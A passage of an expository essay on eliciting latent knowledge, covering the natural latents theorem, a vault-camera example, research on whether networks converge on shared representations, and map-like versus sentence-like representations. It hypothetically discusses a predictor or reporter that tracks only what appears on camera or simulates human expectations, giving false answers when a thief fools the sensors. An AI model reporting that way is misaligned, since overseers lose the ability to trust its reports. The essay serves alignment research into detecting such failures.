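A developer could try to specify a concept with a few facts instead of a full definition. ARC's example is that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and come from the earth's mantle. Training would then search the predictor for something that fits these facts, and the developer would check the result against further facts about diamonds. The list could be much shorter than the human simulator's complete model. The difficulty is keeping the search from returning "whatever people would call a diamond", which fits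 the list just as well.

### Variables that must be translatable

Some concepts may be so useful that any good model of the same world contains them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of this for two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model also has a latent variable, $\Lambda$, which it infers rather than observes.

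Two conditions make a variable a *natural latent*. *Mediation* means that it accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have to do with each other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

*Redundancy* means that either observable is enough to determine it, so that no uncertainty remains:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\Lambda \mid X_1) = \mathrm{Ent}(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

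The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Any reasonably large portion of the gas is enough to measure it. Given the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in a distant portion.

Suppose $\Lambda_H$ is a variable in the human's model, $\Lambda_A$ is a variable in the AI's model, and both satisfy mediation. By the theorem, $\Lambda_H$ is guaranteed to be a function of $\Lambda_A$, whichever mediating variable the AI uses, if and only if $\Lambda_H$ is a natural latent.

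If the human's variable $\Lambda_H$ satisfies redundancy, it can be recovered from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, so it contains only information they share. All shared information passes through the AI's variable $\Lambda_A$, so $\Lambda_A$ must determine $\Lambda_H$. Redundancy is also necessary if this is to hold for every AI variable that satisfies mediation. The AI could use $X_1$ itself, which trivially satisfies mediation, or it could use $X_2$, and $\Lambda_H$ can be a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy.

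The result survives small errors. If mediation fails by $\varepsilon_m$ bits and redundancy by $\varepsilon_r$ bits, then

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\Lambda_H \mid \Lambda_A) \le \varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_r.$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches, so knowing the more common side in one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other. The bound then implies that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

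Whether the diamond is in the vault may well be an approximate natural latent, but a variable in the AI can meet the theorem's conditions and still miss a theft. Suppose two cameras each record only whether a diamond is visible, and they always agree. They are right except in one case in a thousand, when a thief fools both. The uncertainty about the diamond given either camera is at most about 0.011 bits, and the theorem guarantees that any mediating variable in the AI leaves at most about 0.023 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. A variable that records only whether a diamond *appears* on camera also satisfies mediation and stays within this bound. It is wrong only when a thief fools the cameras, but those are the cases the owner needs to know about.

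Other observables might reveal the theft, and the theorem allows any pair of them on which the two models agree. But if the thief keeps the theft from showing in either one, the problem returns. Redundancy requires each observable to reveal the answer, and in ELK's hard cases the observations don't reveal it.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long the translation can be. In the Game of Life, the cells exactly determine whether a D is present, but ARC's concern is that the function from cells to D may be too long for training to favor. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

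### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

If all capable networks came to represent the world in much the same way, researchers might need to learn only one translation. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar convergence in 2024, calling it the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They gave images to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether items close together in one model's activations were also close together in the other's. The agreement was greater for more capable models.

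*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models would agree more even by chance. Larger models have more numbers in each activation, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their captions, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

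They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. With one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. They also used a local measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that both models agree on. With that measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

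This may understate the agreement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction can remove a trend because of how it treats the best match across layers. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models also share relations on a larger scale, which it measures with the shortest network of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared just joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

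Similarity can also come from the models' shared design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Shared design therefore explains a good deal of the similarity, although it doesn't explain why more capable models agree more. Whether models converge also depends on what counts as "the same". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that on a limited set of examples, a permissive enough standard makes convergence almost trivial. Sutter and colleagues' result about alignment maps is an extreme case of this problem.

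*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models converge as overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on *what* they converge to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why measuring similarity can't settle this. A state that responds to dogs and also to horses in bad light is ambiguous, like the earlier detector of faces and face-like objects. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the state could be just as ambiguous there. Landau and Keren recommend studying what each network does with the state.

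Two predictors could agree perfectly about which scenes in the vault are alike because both sort them by how the footage looks. Both would then group a scene containing a fake diamond with scenes containing a real one. The owner needs them to group the fake with the thefts, so their categories must match human ones as well as each other. Training on human writing is an obvious reason why networks might share a representation of what people would say.

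### Maps and sentences

The owner asks a question and wants an answer in words, but the predictor's representation of the room may be more like a map. Even if the two shared exactly the same picture of the room, that picture wouldn't be a set of statements.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Thinking with Maps* (2007), argues that thought can be systematic without being made of sentences. A map combines a limited set of parts according to rules, and anyone who can use a map that shows a church north of a bridge can use one that shows the bridge north of the church. But maps combine their parts differently from sentences. A sentence can state only that the church is north of the bridge, whereas adding a school to the map shows where it is relative to both the church and the bridge. The coordinate network answers new questions in the same way when it acquires one new number.

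A map that corresponds structurally to its target can contain many facts at once, while sentences have to state them one at a time. The longitudes of five cities determine ten facts about which of two cities lies further east. The network stores none of these facts separately, but that is no reason to deny that it represents them, since it can use any of them when asked.

Ordinary maps have no simple way to show that the diamond is in either the bag or the van, or that no thief has ever got in, though Camp discusses extra conventions that would let maps express more. The predictor in the Game of Life can represent some of these statements without new symbols, because it holds many histories with a probability for each. If the diamond is in the bag in some histories and in the van in the rest, a reporter can truthfully say "the bag or the van", although no single history contains the word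 "or".

So a reporter has to do some work, and the kind of work matters. With the coordinate network, it can *read off* that the number for Paris is smaller than the number for Warsaw. It can *derive* that Berlin is the middle city of the five, which follows from the stored numbers even though the network never computes it. But to say how many kilometres separate Paris from Warsaw, it has to *add* information from elsewhere, namely the cities' latitudes and the size of the earth.

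The information a translation adds can be harmless. The direct translator uses a dictionary from outside the predictor, but that dictionary only defines "D" and contains no information about what is on the grid today. The human simulator adds a person's expectations about what is on the grid, and these can replace what the predictor has inferred.

There is no natural point at which to stop deriving facts from what a predictor records. If it records an encrypted message, someone with enough computing time could work out what the message says, but it would be strange to say that the predictor knew. Latent knowledge covers only what the model *uses*, so a reporter shouldn't do difficult reasoning that the predictor never did. It seems acceptable for a reporter to find a pattern of cells but not to break a code. Many cases fall in between, and a long enough dictionary lookup starts to resemble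 a calculation.

An experimenter could detect some harmful additions by adapting the earlier test, which moved the diamond while holding the forecast footage fixed. The new test would change the cells while keeping the counts the same. But a reporter with a wrong dictionary would pass, because its false answers would also depend on the cells. To catch that, the experimenter would need kinds of objects or burglaries that were not used in the reporter's training but that people understand well enough to check.
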